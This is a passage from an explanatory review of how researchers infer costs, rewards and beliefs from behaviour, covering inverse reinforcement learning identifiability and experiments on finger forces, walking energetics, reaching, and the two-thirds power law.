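Setting every v to zero gives r = λ ln π. An agent with this reward likes each action for its own sake, and likes the actions it performs more often more, so this is the kerb cost again. Cao and colleagues say the basic difficulty is separating immediate rewards from future ones. A mouse that turns left may enjoy turning left or may want something at the end of the passage.

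Yamaguchi and colleagues avoided the problem in their study of worms by assuming that reward depended only on the worm's state, not on its actions. That leaves one unknown for each state, and Cao and colleagues give conditions under which such rewards are identifiable. If some movements were rewarding in themselves, the assumption would be false, and the method would attribute their reward to temperatures.

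### When a belief looks like a cost

So far the observer has known what the agent believes. Now suppose the observer doesn't, and sees two birds react to a rustle in the grass. Fleeing when there is no hawk costs a bird 1 unit of lost feeding, and staying when there is one costs it L. If p is the bird's probability that there is a hawk, it should flee when pL is greater than 1 − p. One bird thinks hawks are rare but dreads them, with p at 0.1 and L at 18. The other thinks a hawk is as likely as not but is less afraid, with p at 0.5 and L at 2. In both cases pL is twice 1 − p, so both birds flee. Further evidence, such as a shadow or a long silence, multiplies both birds' odds of a hawk by the same factor, so they will always make the same decision.

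Acerbi, Ma and Vijayakumar, in *A Framework for Testing Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Perception*, state that different combinations of expectations and costs can lead people to make the same estimates from noisy senses. The best estimate depends on what a person expected beforehand (the prior), how probable the sensation would be for each possible state of the world (the likelihood), and the cost of each error. The calculation multiplies these together, so if a person regards some state as twice as likely but minds errors in that state half as much, every estimate stays the same.

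*Free Energy, Value, and Attractors* describes a still more general result from statistics, the complete class theorem. Under this theorem, any admissible decision rule is the best one for at least one combination of prior beliefs and costs. A rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every situation and better in some. Anyone who avoids plainly wasteful choices is therefore acting optimally for some pair of beliefs and costs.

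In practice, the ambiguity depends on the experiment. Acerbi and colleagues simulated a person who sees two flashes and then reproduces the interval between them. They set this person's prior, noise and cost, then tested how well an experimenter could recover the prior from the responses. With 500 trials on short intervals (494 to 847 milliseconds) and 500 on long ones (847 to 1,200 milliseconds), recovery was rather poor. The inferred prior was too narrow because the method could not separate noise in the person's sense of time from noise in their button presses.

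Doubling the number of trials on the short intervals and dropping the long ones helped only slightly. Measuring the finger's noise in a separate experiment removed most of the ambiguity, and that design had a 79 per cent chance of recovering the prior more accurately than any of the others. Rewarding people only for nearly exact answers made the recovery worse, although one might expect it to pin down the cost. It was also hard to infer from the simulated responses how steeply the cost rose with error, so Acerbi and colleagues advise caution about published claims on the cost people use in such tasks. In a second simulation, on judging the speed of moving objects, the method recovered the prior reliably, so the trade-off does not badly affect every experiment.

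All this assumes that people have separate beliefs and costs to recover. They might instead have learned, by trial and error, a single rule for turning sensations into actions. In *Validating model-based Bayesian integration using prior–cost metamers*, Sohn and Jazayeri (2021) used the ambiguity to test which is true. In colour vision, metamers are different mixtures of light that look the same. Prior–cost metamers are different pairs of a prior and a cost that require the same behaviour, and Sohn and Jazayeri observed what people did when the experiment switched from one pair to another.

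Suppose that people reproduce intervals averaging 600 milliseconds, that exact answers score best, and that their expectations are as reliable as their senses. The best answer is then halfway between the sensed interval and 600, so someone who senses 700 should produce 650. Now suppose that the intervals average 700 and that answers 50 milliseconds too short score best. Someone who senses 700 should estimate 700, subtract 50 and again produce 650. The best answer is the same in both cases for every sensed interval.

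If a switch calls for no change in behaviour, a person who has learned only a rule has no reason to respond differently, but one who combines a belief about the intervals with a belief about the scoring has to revise both, and may revise one faster than the other. If she learns the new average first, she will produce 700 for a while. A temporary error after such a switch is therefore a sign that she holds the two beliefs separately.

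Sohn and Jazayeri applied the test to two tasks traditionally explained by separate priors and costs. In interval timing, people's sensitivity to the switches supported this explanation. In visuomotor rotation, where a cursor moves at an angle to the hand that controls it, the results did not support that explanation. People may therefore behave as the theory predicts without using a prior or a cost function. A cost function fitted to their behaviour in the rotation task would summarise a learned rule, and might not predict how they would respond if the scoring changed.

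Researchers usually settle the trade-off between costs and beliefs by assuming the shape of one of them. Niehues, Straub and Rothkopf (2026), in *People's cost functions in sensorimotor decision-making reveal complex effort costs*, note that models of perception and action very often use quadratic costs and bell-shaped priors, although several studies of movement have pointed to costs of other shapes. If the true cost is not quadratic, fitting a quadratic one may attribute the difference to the person's beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that still more combinations fit the same behaviour if the observer does not know how rational the agent is.

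### Changing the surroundings

The mouse's behaviour didn't show whether it preferred the den or the stream, because it could always choose the tree. An experimenter can fence off the tree to see which of the other two it chooses. To measure how much the mouse likes the stream, the experimenter can set the value of the den at 0 and the tree at 1, then offer a choice between the stream and a door that leads to the tree with probability p and otherwise to the den. If the mouse takes the door when p is 0.5, the stream is worth less than 0.5, and the next trial can use 0.25. Each choice halves the range of possible values, so ten choices narrow it to about a thousandth of its original width.

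Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can set up any environment needs only a few to learn the reward as fully as behaviour allows, and that this number grows only logarithmically. An experimenter limited to certain environments can do nearly as well as the best possible plan by choosing, at each step, the one expected to give the most information. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning (2017)* notes that most earlier studies used a single fixed environment, and that even those with several aimed to imitate the agent in those environments rather than predict its behaviour in others.

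The cursor shows how a second environment can separate beliefs from costs. Suppose the experimenter makes the cursor less stable by adding 1 to a, and the person gets used to it. Solving the earlier equation for k gives k = a + √(a² + q/r), so the three explanations of her original behaviour now disagree:

| Value of a at first | Ratio q/r inferred from k = 2 | Predicted k after the change |
|---|---|---|
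| 0 | 4 | 3.24 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3.56 |
| 1 | 0 | 4.00 |

Under the kerb cost, (u + 2x)², k should stay at 2. A new environment can also expose terms that used to cancel. If a was 0 at first, only the joystick moved the cursor, so a cross term in the person's cost had no effect. After the change, that term lowers the predicted k from 3.24 to 2.73 if s and r are both 1.

Cao and colleagues prove that observing an agent in two sufficiently different environments, or with two discount factors in the same environment, determines its reward up to a constant, given the assumed pattern of error. For example, a mouse that turns left to reach something at the end of the passage will do so less often if it becomes impatient, while a mouse that likes turning left for its own sake will turn left just as often. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning (2022)*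 extends the analysis to two or three agents that share a reward but differ in their surroundings or their patience.

Experimenters cannot set an animal's discount factor, and measuring it is hard. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons (2024)* examines what happens when the observer has to infer it. In a small artificial problem with two agents, the researchers found a reward that reproduced both agents' behaviour exactly for every pair of discount factors they tried. About 40 per cent of those rewards predicted behaviour poorly in new tasks. Observing two agents is enough to infer the reward when their discount factors are known, but in this problem it was not enough to infer the discount factors too.

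### How much ambiguity a purpose can tolerate

Whether the remaining ambiguity about the reward matters depends on how the reward will be used. Skalse and colleagues define data as sufficient for a purpose if every reward that fits the data gives the same result for that purpose. Most kinds of data they studied meet this criterion for finding the best policy in the environment where the agent was observed.

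Predicting behaviour in a changed environment is much harder. Suppose that half of all flowers are full and we infer from a bee's choices that a visit to a flower is worth 5 units on average. She may get 10 from a full flower and nothing from an empty one, 5 from each, or nothing from a full one and 10 from an empty one. All three possibilities fit her choices, because only the average affects them. If 90 per cent of flowers are full the next summer, the average value of a visit will be 9, 5 or 1 respectively. Skalse and colleagues consider rewards that can depend on where an action leads, as the bee's does. They prove that even if we know exactly how much the agent values each action in the old environment, an action whose outcome probabilities have changed could have any average reward in the new one.

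That result depends on allowing every conceivable reward. A biologist would assume that bees don't prefer empty flowers, and the observer could then conclude that a visit is worth at least 5 in the better summer. That assumption comes from knowing what bees eat, not from observing the bee's choices.

The mathematics also rests on an assumption about how agents discount delayed rewards. In the standard theory, each step of delay reduces a reward by the same fraction, but some researchers model agents as hyperbolic discounters, for whom the first moments of waiting reduce a reward most steeply. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting (2024)* notes that the earlier formal results on identifiability, including those of Cao and of Skalse and their colleagues, all assume standard discounting. Researchers had already built methods for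 inferring the rewards of hyperbolic discounters, but had not worked out which rewards could be told apart with those methods.

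## Can experiments separate rival costs, and do fitted costs predict new behaviour?

Minimum variance and minimum effort predict almost the same reaching movement because the random error in a muscle grows with the command. To separate the two costs, an experimenter needs a task in which they predict different actions.

Suppose that a person has to press with two fingers so that the forces add up to 10 newtons, about the weight of a litre of water. At any given force, the second finger is twice as unsteady as the first. If the forces are u₁ and u₂, the random errors have standard deviations ku₁ and 2ku₂, and the variance of the total is

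k²(u₁² + 4u₂²).

This is lowest when u₁ is four times u₂, so a person who minimises variance should press with 8 and 2 newtons. A person who minimises squared force, u₁² + u₂², should press with 5 and 5. Someone who gives equal weight to u₁² + 4u₂² and u₁² + u₂² should press with 7.1 and 2.9, so the split people choose indicates how much each cost matters to them.

### Sharing a force between two fingers

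O'Sullivan, Burdet and Diedrichsen (2009), in *Dissociating Variability and Effort as Determinants of Coordination*, ran this test on 15 people. Each person pressed on two force sensors, using the index or little finger of each hand, and held the total force at 4, 8, 12 or 16 newtons for seven seconds. A line on a screen showed only the total, and smaller squared errors earned more points. In separate trials, the researchers measured how steady and how strong each finger was. On average, the standard deviation was 0.82 per cent of the force for the right index finger and 1.61 per cent for the left little finger, a ratio close to the factor of two in the example.

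People gave more of the work to the steadier finger, but they shared the force much more evenly than minimum variance predicts. They may also have favoured the index finger for its strength rather than its steadiness, since it was about twice as strong as the little finger and using the stronger finger more would reduce fatigue. O'Sullivan and colleagues therefore fitted a mixture of three costs: variance, squared force, and squared force after dividing each finger's force by its maximum.

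For a right index finger and a left little finger with average measurements, minimising variance would put 79 per cent of the force on the index finger, and minimising relative force would put 81 per cent there. These predictions are so close that data from average fingers could hardly separate the two costs. The experiment could separate them only because strength and steadiness were not perfectly matched (strength and unsteadiness had a correlation of −0.48), and some people had weak but steady fingers.

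Squared force had by far the largest weight, and variance made up about 13 per cent of the cost. A model without variance fitted clearly worse. The researchers had scaled the three costs so that equal weights would mean equal influence on the split, so the percentages are easier to interpret than the shares of total cost that Berret and colleagues calculated for reaching.

A weight of 13 per cent seems low for people who were earning points for accuracy, but they may not have noticed how little accuracy they were losing. The researchers calculated that the chosen splits should have raised the standard deviation only 7.2 per cent above the lowest possible value. The low weight may therefore partly reflect what people could learn from the task. The large weight on squared force also does not show that people were saving energy. When a finger presses without moving, its energy use depends mainly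 on the sum of its force over time, and the total for two fingers is the same however they divide the work.

The weights also change with the force required. Kolossiatis, Charalambous and Burdet (2016), in *How Variability and Effort Determine Coordination at Large Forces*, repeated the experiment with 14 people and total forces of up to 28 newtons. They confirmed the earlier result at low forces. From about 20 newtons upwards, relative force had about as much weight as absolute force. Variance had little weight at any force level.

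With fixed weights, the model predicts the same percentage split at every total force, so weights estimated at low forces would not have predicted how people split high ones. People's preferences may have changed, but some of the shift towards the stronger finger may also have been unavoidable. The average little finger in this study could produce at most 12.7 newtons, and splitting a total of 28 newtons evenly would have required 14 from each finger.

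### How people penalise a miss

O'Sullivan and colleagues assumed that the cost of an error grows with its square, as most models of movement do. Konrad Körding and Daniel Wolpert tested that assumption in 2004 by controlling how skewed people's errors were. Suppose four shots in five land exactly where a person aims, and the fifth lands 5 centimetres to the right. To minimise the average squared error, the person should aim 1 centimetre to the left of the target. To minimise the average distance from the target, they should aim straight at it. If the cost grows as the error to the power of 1.5, the best aim is 0.3 centimetres to the left.

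Körding and Wolpert could therefore infer the cost of a miss from people's average aim. They found that this cost grew roughly as the square of the error for small misses and more slowly for large ones. Models that minimise squared error are a good approximation but, as *Interference and Shaping in Sensorimotor Adaptations with Rewards* notes, they penalise large errors too heavily.

Misses in one direction may also cost more than misses in the other, which is harder to measure because beliefs can have the same effect. A woman throwing a bean bag at a target 4 metres away might land it at 3 metres on average. She may expect targets to be about 2 metres away and give that expectation as much weight as her eyes, or she may judge the distance correctly and throw short to save effort. *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors* (Straub, Niehues and colleagues, 2024) shows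 by simulation that making the target harder to see can separate the two explanations. If she expects near targets, dim light that reduces the weight on her eyes from a half to a third will shorten her average throw to 2.7 metres. If she is saving effort and expects targets at about 4 metres, she will still throw 3 metres.

In the simulation, 45 trials at each of two levels of visibility recovered both the belief and the cost of effort with good precision, while 90 trials at a single level left both more uncertain.

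*Revisiting Cost Functions in Sensorimotor Decision-Making* (Niehues, Straub and Rothkopf, 2025) applied the same group's method to data others had published on five tasks: throwing bean bags, producing a set force, reproducing a time interval, sliding a virtual puck, and reproducing a distance on a bicycle. In every task the best-fitting cost was asymmetric, unlike squared error alone, and in four tasks it included a separate term for effort. In most tasks people's inferred expectations matched the real range of targets fairly well. Niehues and colleagues draw the same conclusion about the shape of the cost in their 2026 work.

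These results are good evidence against the usual squared error, but weaker evidence for any particular replacement. The best-fitting cost is only the best of those the researchers tested, and for some of the data the candidates fit almost equally well. When Straub and colleagues fitted one person's puck slides, the comparison between costs was inconclusive. For one person in the force task, the expectation they inferred depended heavily on the cost they assumed.

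### Changing what a movement costs

Another way to test a proposed cost is to change the conditions so that the usual movement no longer minimises it, and see whether people move differently. Kistemaker, Wong and Gribble (2010), in *The central nervous system does not minimize energy cost in arm movements*, had people reach while holding a robotic handle. The handle pushed on the hand so that the path using the least energy differed substantially from their normal one. After long practice, people still moved as they did without the forces, and used much more energy than they needed to. Even after they were made to practise the lowest-energy path, they returned to their usual one when free to choose.

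That result left other costs open, so the same researchers designed an experiment to change the cost to the muscles and the smoothness of the movement independently. Kistemaker, Wong and Gribble (2014), in *The cost of moving optimally*, assigned 49 men to seven groups. For some groups, forces from the handle made a path that curved to the right best for costs such as squared muscle activation and torque change, but did not change the best path for jerk. For some groups, the screen showed the hand up to 3 centimetres to one side of its true position in the middle of the reach, and correctly at both ends. This distortion changed how smooth the movement looked, but not the cost to the muscles. Nobody in a pilot study had noticed a distortion of that size.

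A mixture of the jerk people saw and the jerk they felt accounted for the paths they took, but none of the costs based on muscle commands or forces did. Kistemaker and colleagues conclude that the brain plans the path of the hand before working out which muscles to use.

People normally choose the step rate that uses the least energy at a given speed. In *Humans Can Continuously Optimize Energetic Cost during Walking*, Selinger, O'Connor and colleagues (2015) changed which rate that was by fitting people with motorised braces that resisted knee bending. On some days the braces resisted more as the step rate rose, which moved the lowest-energy rate below the usual one. On other days they resisted more as the step rate fell, which moved the lowest-energy rate above the usual one. People walked on a treadmill at 1.25 metres a second while the researchers measured their metabolic energy use from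 their breath.

Nobody adapted in the first 12 minutes. The researchers then led people through a wide range of fast and slow step rates for 15 minutes, partly with a metronome, and let them choose their own rate again. People took 5.7 per cent fewer steps per minute when fast stepping was penalised, and 6.9 per cent more when slow stepping was. These changes reduced their energy use by 8.1 and 4.0 per cent respectively, and stepping slightly faster or slower would not have saved more.

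Avoiding the resistance cannot explain the change, because the step rate with the least resistance was not the one that used the least energy. When the metronome held people at a rate with low resistance and then stopped, they returned within seconds to a rate at which the braces resisted more. Selinger and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot exclude every other goal, but any alternative would have to predict shifts in the same directions and of about the same size. *Behavioural energetics in human locomotion*, a 2025 review, describes later experiments that found similar shifts in step width and in the balance between left and right steps.

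Jeremy Wong co-wrote both the reaching and the walking studies, and their findings are compatible. Kistemaker and colleagues concluded that energy is not a dominant influence on the path of a reach. Energy could still be one term in the cost of reaching, outweighed by a preference for smooth, straight paths, and it could influence walking more.

The amounts of energy differ too. Selinger's walkers used about 4 to 5.5 watts per kilogram of body weight, or at least 280 watts for a 70-kilogram person. Four per cent of that is 11 watts, twice the net power that people in Wong and colleagues' later study used to swing both arms slowly. The energy wasted in the reaching study is also less certain than the energy saved in walking because, as Wong and colleagues point out, the 2010 study relied on a model of muscle energy use without testing it physiologically.

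What people see also affects how they move. In *Sensory Agreement Guides Kinetic Energy Optimization of Arm Movements during Object Manipulation* (Farshchiansadegh, Melendez-Calderon and colleagues, 2016), 24 people moved one end of a virtual object made of two hinged rods. A curved path passed the least mechanical energy to the object. Eight people saw the rods and felt their weight through a robotic handle, and with practice their paths curved towards the lowest-energy one, though not all the way. Eight others felt the rods but saw only a dot, and they kept moving straight. The last eight saw the rods but felt a simple weight, for which a straight path took the least energy, and they also moved straight, so seeing the rods was not enough to make people's paths curve.

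Kistemaker's volunteers also had no visible object to explain the forces on their hands. They may have treated these forces as a disturbance to resist rather than as a property of something they were moving. If so, their straight paths are as much evidence of how they understood the task as of whether they care about energy.

The timing of the observation also matters. An observer who saw only the first 12 minutes with the braces on would have concluded that walkers do not minimise energy. Making the waste more obvious might not have prompted the walkers to adapt. In *Increasing the gradient of energetic cost does not initiate adaptation*, Simha, Wong and colleagues (2021) found that even a steeper rise in energy use does not make walkers start adapting.

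### Predicting the same people near a cliff

Each of these experiments tested whether a particular cost matters. A transfer test is more demanding, because a researcher fits a whole cost function in one setting and then uses it to predict behaviour in another without refitting. Mehrdad and colleagues found that one set of changing weights suits reaches from five postures, but this was not a transfer test because they fitted those weights to all five postures at once.

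In *An Examination of the Generalizability of Motor Costs* (2013), Berniker, O'Brien and colleagues ran such a test on eight people. A cursor crossed a screen from left to right in about 1.7 seconds, and people pushed or pulled on a fixed handle to steer it up or down. The cursor responded to these forces as an 80-kilogram object would. People earned up to 100 points, with more for finishing closer to a target halfway up the right-hand edge.

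In the plain setting nothing else happened. In the cliff setting, a force of 65 newtons pulled the cursor down whenever it dropped below the middle of the screen, and people had to push hard to bring it back. Two more settings added random jolts to the cliff, small in one and large in the other. The points for finishing near the target stayed the same, so if people's sense of effort also stayed the same, one cost function should have explained behaviour in all four settings.

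The researchers wrote the cost as a weighted sum of the squares of four quantities: the cursor's position, its speed, the force on the handle, and how fast that force changed. The first three each had one weight during the movement and another at its end, which made seven weights. They used the points to set the weight on the final position, and fitted the other six, along with the size of the person's own random error, to each person's behaviour in the plain setting. They then used the same weights to compute how that person should steer in the other three settings. For each of the eight people in each setting, they compared four measures with the predictions: the cursor's greatest height, its average height, and the strongest push in each direction. This made 32 comparisons per setting. The table gives averages across people.

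| Setting | Average height, people (cm) | Average height, predicted (cm) | Strongest downward force, people (N) | Strongest downward force, predicted (N) | Correlation of height over time | Failed comparisons (of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.80 | 1.65 | 7.2 | 3.8 | 0.97 | 19 |
| Cliff | 2.06 | 2.19 | 12.1 | 7.6 | 0.94 | 25 |
| Cliff, small jolts | 3.73 | 5.33 | 49.9 | 39.1 | 0.88 | 29 |
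| Cliff, large jolts | 4.99 | 6.69 | 59.5 | 51.8 | 0.95 | 27 |

The fitted costs correctly predicted that people would steer farther above the cliff and push harder as the danger grew. But in most of the individual comparisons, the person differed from the prediction by more than chance would explain. Every person differed from the prediction on at least one measure in every setting.

The correlations were high despite these failures because a correlation compares only the shapes of two curves. If a person's cursor is at heights of 2, 4, 3 and 0 centimetres at four moments and the model predicts 4, 8, 6 and 0, the correlation is a perfect 1, although the predicted cursor is twice as far from the cliff. Also, every cursor started above the middle and finished near the target, so even a poor model would have produced a roughly similar curve. The correlation was lower when the researchers included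 speed, force and variability, falling to 0.64 with large jolts.

In the plain setting, 19 of the 32 comparisons failed, whereas only one or two would have failed by chance if the fitted cost functions had been exactly right. A change in people's costs between settings cannot explain these failures, because the weights came from the plain setting. Even there, the model predicted little more than half of the strongest downward force. The 25 to 29 failures near the cliff would have been strong evidence that people's costs do not carry over if only one or two comparisons had failed in the plain setting. But the failures near the cliff may come from the same flaw in the model, made worse by larger forces.

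The number of failures doesn't show how large the errors were, because with so many trials for each person, even a very small difference can fail the test. In the plain setting, the greatest height averaged 2.57 centimetres, compared with a prediction of 2.63. With jolts, the errors were much larger, and people flew lower and pushed harder than predicted. We would expect this if the true cost of force rises less steeply than the square of the force. Weights fitted to pushes of a few newtons would then exaggerate the cost of a 50-newton push, and the model would predict paths farther from the cliff that avoid such pushes.

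Berniker and colleagues give two possible explanations. The first is that the cost functions are right but people fell short of the best behaviour, perhaps because they needed more practice with the cliff and the jolts. The researchers doubt this, because people had many practice trials and their behaviour settled after about 100. The second is that people behaved optimally and the model was wrong. The true cost may include higher powers, or terms that multiply one quantity by another. People may also use different costs for different tasks, change them with experience, or use no cost function at all. The researchers could neither confirm nor rule out that people kept the same sense of effort. They write that a cost function that fails to predict behaviour elsewhere is little more than "a sophisticated exercise in curve fitting".

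Even so, the fitted costs predicted people's average height near the cliff to within 1.7 centimetres, compared with 3.2 centimetres for the assumption that people would steer with a cliff and large jolts just as they had in the plain setting. The individual weights may have contributed little to this advantage, since almost any cost that penalises both missing the target and pushing hard would lead a person to keep away from the edge. Predicting each person's behaviour from someone else's weights would show how much the individual fits contributed.

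## Can a limit of the body be mistaken for a goal?

When Kolossiatis and colleagues asked for larger forces, people may have relied more on their stronger finger partly because the little finger was too weak to do its share. Researchers who leave such a limit out of their model may attribute its effects to a preference. Sometimes the model will fit just as well, because the limit and the preference lead to the same formula.

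### Noise that looks like effort

Suppose a man has to press on a sensor with a force of F newtons. If his average force is m, the random error in it has a standard deviation of am. He cares only about accuracy, so he minimises the average squared error, which is the square of his average miss plus the variance of his force:

(m − F)² + a²m².

A woman with perfectly steady muscles dislikes effort, and puts a weight of r on squared force. She minimises

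(m − F)² + rm².

If r equals a², the two formulas are identical and give the same best average force, m = F/(1 + a²). With a at 0.1 and a target of 20 newtons, both people should press with 19.8 newtons. He presses slightly too lightly because a weaker push is steadier, and she does because it takes less effort. For someone who is unsteady and also dislikes effort, the weight on squared force is a² + r, and the observer can learn only the sum.

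The same is true when several muscles share a task. If their errors are independent, a muscle producing force mᵢ adds a²mᵢ² to the variance. A person who wants only accuracy therefore minimises a sum of squares, which is also the usual formula for effort. *Cosine Tuning Minimizes Motor Errors* (Todorov, 2002) shows that adding a penalty on squared muscle activity makes the total force fall further short of the target but doesn't change the best pattern of activity across muscles.

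Todorov also had eight people squeeze a force sensor with one hand or both, at 11 target forces from 3 to 33 newtons. Sharing the force between two hands should halve each hand's random error, and two independent errors of half the size combine to about 0.71 of the original. One-handed force should therefore vary 1.41 times as much as two-handed force, and the measured ratio was 1.42. People also pressed slightly too lightly, by substantially more than their noise could explain. Todorov thinks a dislike of effort most likely explains the difference. Measuring the noise separately lets researchers subtract its share of the shortfall, but effort need not explain the rest. People might instead misjudge their own noise, or mind large errors more than the squared-error formula assumes.

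### Limits that look like penalties

A cyclist wants to ride 30 kilometres as fast as possible, but she has eaten too little to spend more than 400 kilojoules on the ride. Suppose that riding at v kilometres an hour takes 1,800/v minutes and uses v² kilojoules. Her best speed is 20 kilometres an hour, which uses exactly 400 kilojoules and takes 90 minutes. Her brother has plenty of energy but dislikes spending it, and he minimises

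1,800/v + λv²,

where λ is the number of extra minutes he would accept to save a kilojoule. Setting the slope to zero gives λ = 900/v³, so if λ is 0.1125, he also rides at 20.

The number 0.1125 also applies to the sister, because one more kilojoule would let her arrive about 0.11 minutes earlier. Mathematicians call this rate the multiplier on the limit. In a wide class of problems, a hard limit leads to the same best behaviour as a penalty whose weight equals the multiplier. An observer who sees the two cyclists ride past together can't tell which one is short of energy.

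An observer could tell the siblings apart by changing either the limit or the energy needed at each speed. If both eat another 500 kilojoules of food, the sister speeds up to 30 and her multiplier drops to 0.033, while her brother still rides at 20. A headwind that doubles the energy used at every speed slows the sister to 14.1, so she still uses 400 kilojoules. Her brother slows only to 15.9 and now uses 504.

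The same ambiguity arises in Todorov's model of muscles that pull in different directions. The nervous system may fix the muscles' total activity, perhaps to keep a joint stiff by tensing opposing muscles. Or it may leave the total free, while each unit of activity adds a fixed penalty that, in the model, comes from noise. In both cases, the best activity for each muscle is a constant plus a multiple of the cosine of the angle between its pull and the desired force, with negative values set to zero. A recording at one force could therefore fit either explanation.

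Todorov's solutions differ when the person has to press harder. If the total activity is fixed, fewer muscles should be active, because the activity has to be concentrated in those that pull most nearly in the right direction. More muscles should be active if the cost per unit of activity is fixed instead.

In practice it is hard to change a limit without also changing a cost. *The reserve of joint torque determines movement coordination* compares seated people's reaches with and without a dumbbell, and relates their coordination to how much strength they have in reserve. A dumbbell brings the arm closer to its maximum strength, but it also adds to the work of each reach. Strength training would separate the two better, because it raises the limit while the weight stays the same.

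### Why the hand slows down in curves

When people trace an ellipse quickly, the hand slows down where the path bends sharply. If R is the radius of the circle that best matches the path at a given point, the hand's speed there is roughly

v = K R^(1/3),

where K sets the overall pace. Where the radius is eight times smaller, the hand moves half as fast. Researchers call this the two-thirds power law, because the angular speed v/R grows as the two-thirds power of the curvature 1/R.

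*Biological kinematics* (Fraser, Di Luca and Cook, 2025) traces the formula to a 1983 paper by Lacquaniti and colleagues and lists later studies that found it in eye movements, walking and monkeys' drawings. A hand could in principle follow an ellipse at any speed, so some researchers took the law to be a rule that the nervous system uses to plan movements. Recordings from monkeys' motor cortex supported this view, because neural activity there followed the law too.

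Gribble and Ostry (1996), in *Origins of the Power Law Relation Between Movement Velocity and Curvature*, showed that the power law can appear even when the commands don't specify it. They simulated an arm with two joints and six spring-like muscles. The commands moved the arm's equilibrium position, the position where the arm would come to rest, at a constant speed around an ellipse 20 centimetres long and 10 wide. If the hand had kept up perfectly, the exponent would have been 0. Across 16 simulations, which varied the ellipse's location and orientation and the pace of the movement, the exponent averaged 0.33 with a standard deviation of 0.02. The hand trailed behind the equilibrium position, so when that position rounded the sharp end of the ellipse and started back, the muscles pulled against the hand's motion and slowed it.

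Gribble and Ostry also found the law in a simulated weight on two springs at right angles, with no controller at all. If the springs are equally stiff, the weight's position is x = A cos ωt and y = B sin ωt, which traces an ellipse. The radius of curvature is then R = v³/(ABω³), so

v = ω(AB)^(1/3) R^(1/3),

which is exactly the power law.

A physical robot arm can also slow down in curves. In *Hierarchical Control of Visually-Guided Movements in a 3D-Printed Robot Arm*, the arm followed a point that moved around an ellipse at constant speed. When the point moved slowly, the arm kept pace. At the fastest setting, 0.83 rounds a second, the arm slowed down as the curve tightened, following a power law between speed and curvature with an exponent of about one third.

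In 2001 Stefan Schaal and Dagmar Sternad looked for conditions in which human movement departs from the law by having five people draw ellipses of various sizes in the air with the whole arm. The law fitted less well as the ellipses grew, and for large ones the exponent was off by 30 to 40 per cent, according to *Reinforcement learning control of a biomechanical model of the upper extremity*. Schaal and Sternad argued that the law is a by-product of smooth, rhythmic swings at the joints. In a small drawing, the hand's position changes almost in proportion to the joint angles, so sine waves at the joints produce sine waves at the hand, which obey the law. In a large drawing, the geometry of the arm distorts the sine waves at the hand. This explains why the law fails for large drawings, but not whether the nervous system or the muscles make the swings smooth.

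Mechanics may not fully explain the law linking speed to curvature. Gribble and Ostry warned that their simulations did not rule out that the law is partly planned. In *Features of Free Motion Persist in Constrained Actions*, Hermus, Sternad and Hogan had people turn a crank, which kept the hand on a circle, and used a model of the arm to subtract the effects of its mechanics. Speed still varied with curvature in the underlying motion that remained, which suggests that neural commands contribute. That conclusion depends on the model of the arm being accurate.

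Some of the evidence for the power law may come from the way researchers analyse their data. Fraser and colleagues describe a simulation in which Maoz and colleagues added random errors of about 2 millimetres to ellipses traced at constant speed. The usual analysis then produced a power law that was not in the original movement.

The exponent also varies with the shape. Huh and Sejnowski calculated that minimum jerk predicts an exponent of 0.33 for an ellipse, more for a spiral and less for a rounded polygon, and their measurements matched. This is good evidence that people draw smoothly, but it doesn't show that they plan to. Fraser and colleagues conclude that the mechanism behind the law is still unknown.

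### How a springy arm hides the cost

The springiness of an arm can also make two different goals look the same. In *Body Mechanics, Optimality, and Sensory Feedback in the Human Control of Complex Objects*, Razavian, Sadeghi and colleagues (2023) had 11 people use a robotic handle to move a virtual cup 32.5 centimetres sideways without losing the ball that rolled inside it. Each person made 200 of these movements, and 200 more with the ball fixed in place. In half the movements, the handle gave a 20-newton jolt lasting 20 milliseconds.

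The researchers compared these movements with simulations that minimised either jerk or effort, with effort defined as the squared command to the muscles. At first the simulated arm had no springiness, and the two costs were easy to tell apart. With the ball rolling, minimum effort produced two peaks in the cup's speed and minimum jerk produced one, while people's speed levelled off in the middle. The researchers then added a spring and a damper to represent the arm's impedance, its resistance to being pushed off course. Both costs now matched people's movements about equally well, and the difference between their errors was not statistically significant in any of the four conditions, with or without the rolling ball and with or without expected jolts.

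People's responses to unexpected jolts are good evidence that impedance belongs in the model. The cup's acceleration peaked within 5 milliseconds of the end of the jolt, while the fastest reflexes in the arm take at least 20 milliseconds to begin. The simulation without impedance took about 150 milliseconds to reach a comparable acceleration.

The costs agree partly because the researchers chose the stiffness and damping that best suited each one. The average damping was 18 newton-seconds per metre for minimum jerk and 9 for minimum effort, so measuring each person's damping separately might make the costs distinguishable again. After adding the spring, the researchers also had the simulation minimise the jerk of the point pulling on the spring, because minimising the jerk of the cup itself would have produced the same movement as before. Razavian and colleagues suggest that body mechanics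 may make the brain's control principles "fundamentally unobservable", but they caution that other tasks may give different results.

### Using muscles out of habit

If people minimise a cost that depends on their muscles, they should use a muscle differently when its effect changes. *Muscle Coordination Is Habitual Rather than Optimal* (de Rugy, Loeb and Carroll, 2012) tested this in four experiments with 15 people, some of whom took part in more than one. Each person's wrist was held still while they pushed in one of 16 directions to move a cursor to a target. Electrodes recorded the activity of five wrist muscles, and a computer used the recordings to estimate the force and move the cursor. The researchers could therefore change a muscle's effect on the cursor without altering the muscle itself.

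In the first experiment, the researchers disconnected one of the muscles from the cursor for six people. The muscle's activity nearly tripled and had not fallen after 768 attempts over about an hour and a half, although anyone trying to save effort should have stopped using it. People hit the targets by pushing harder and in different directions, but they used their usual combination of muscles for each push. Scaling those combinations up or down explained 85 per cent of the variation in muscle activity.

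The second experiment made one muscle noisier without making it more tiring to use, which separates accuracy from effort. If people were minimising variance, they would have shifted work to the neighbouring muscles. Instead, they used the noisy muscle as much as before, and activity in its neighbours rose by only about 3 per cent.

In both experiments, what people saw on the screen conflicted with what they felt in the wrist. The researchers therefore weakened a real muscle by stretching it while electrical pulses made it contract, which cut its force by an estimated 15 to 72 per cent. A model that minimised squared muscle activity predicted that people would use the weakened muscle 1.17 times as much as before, but they used it 1.80 times as much.

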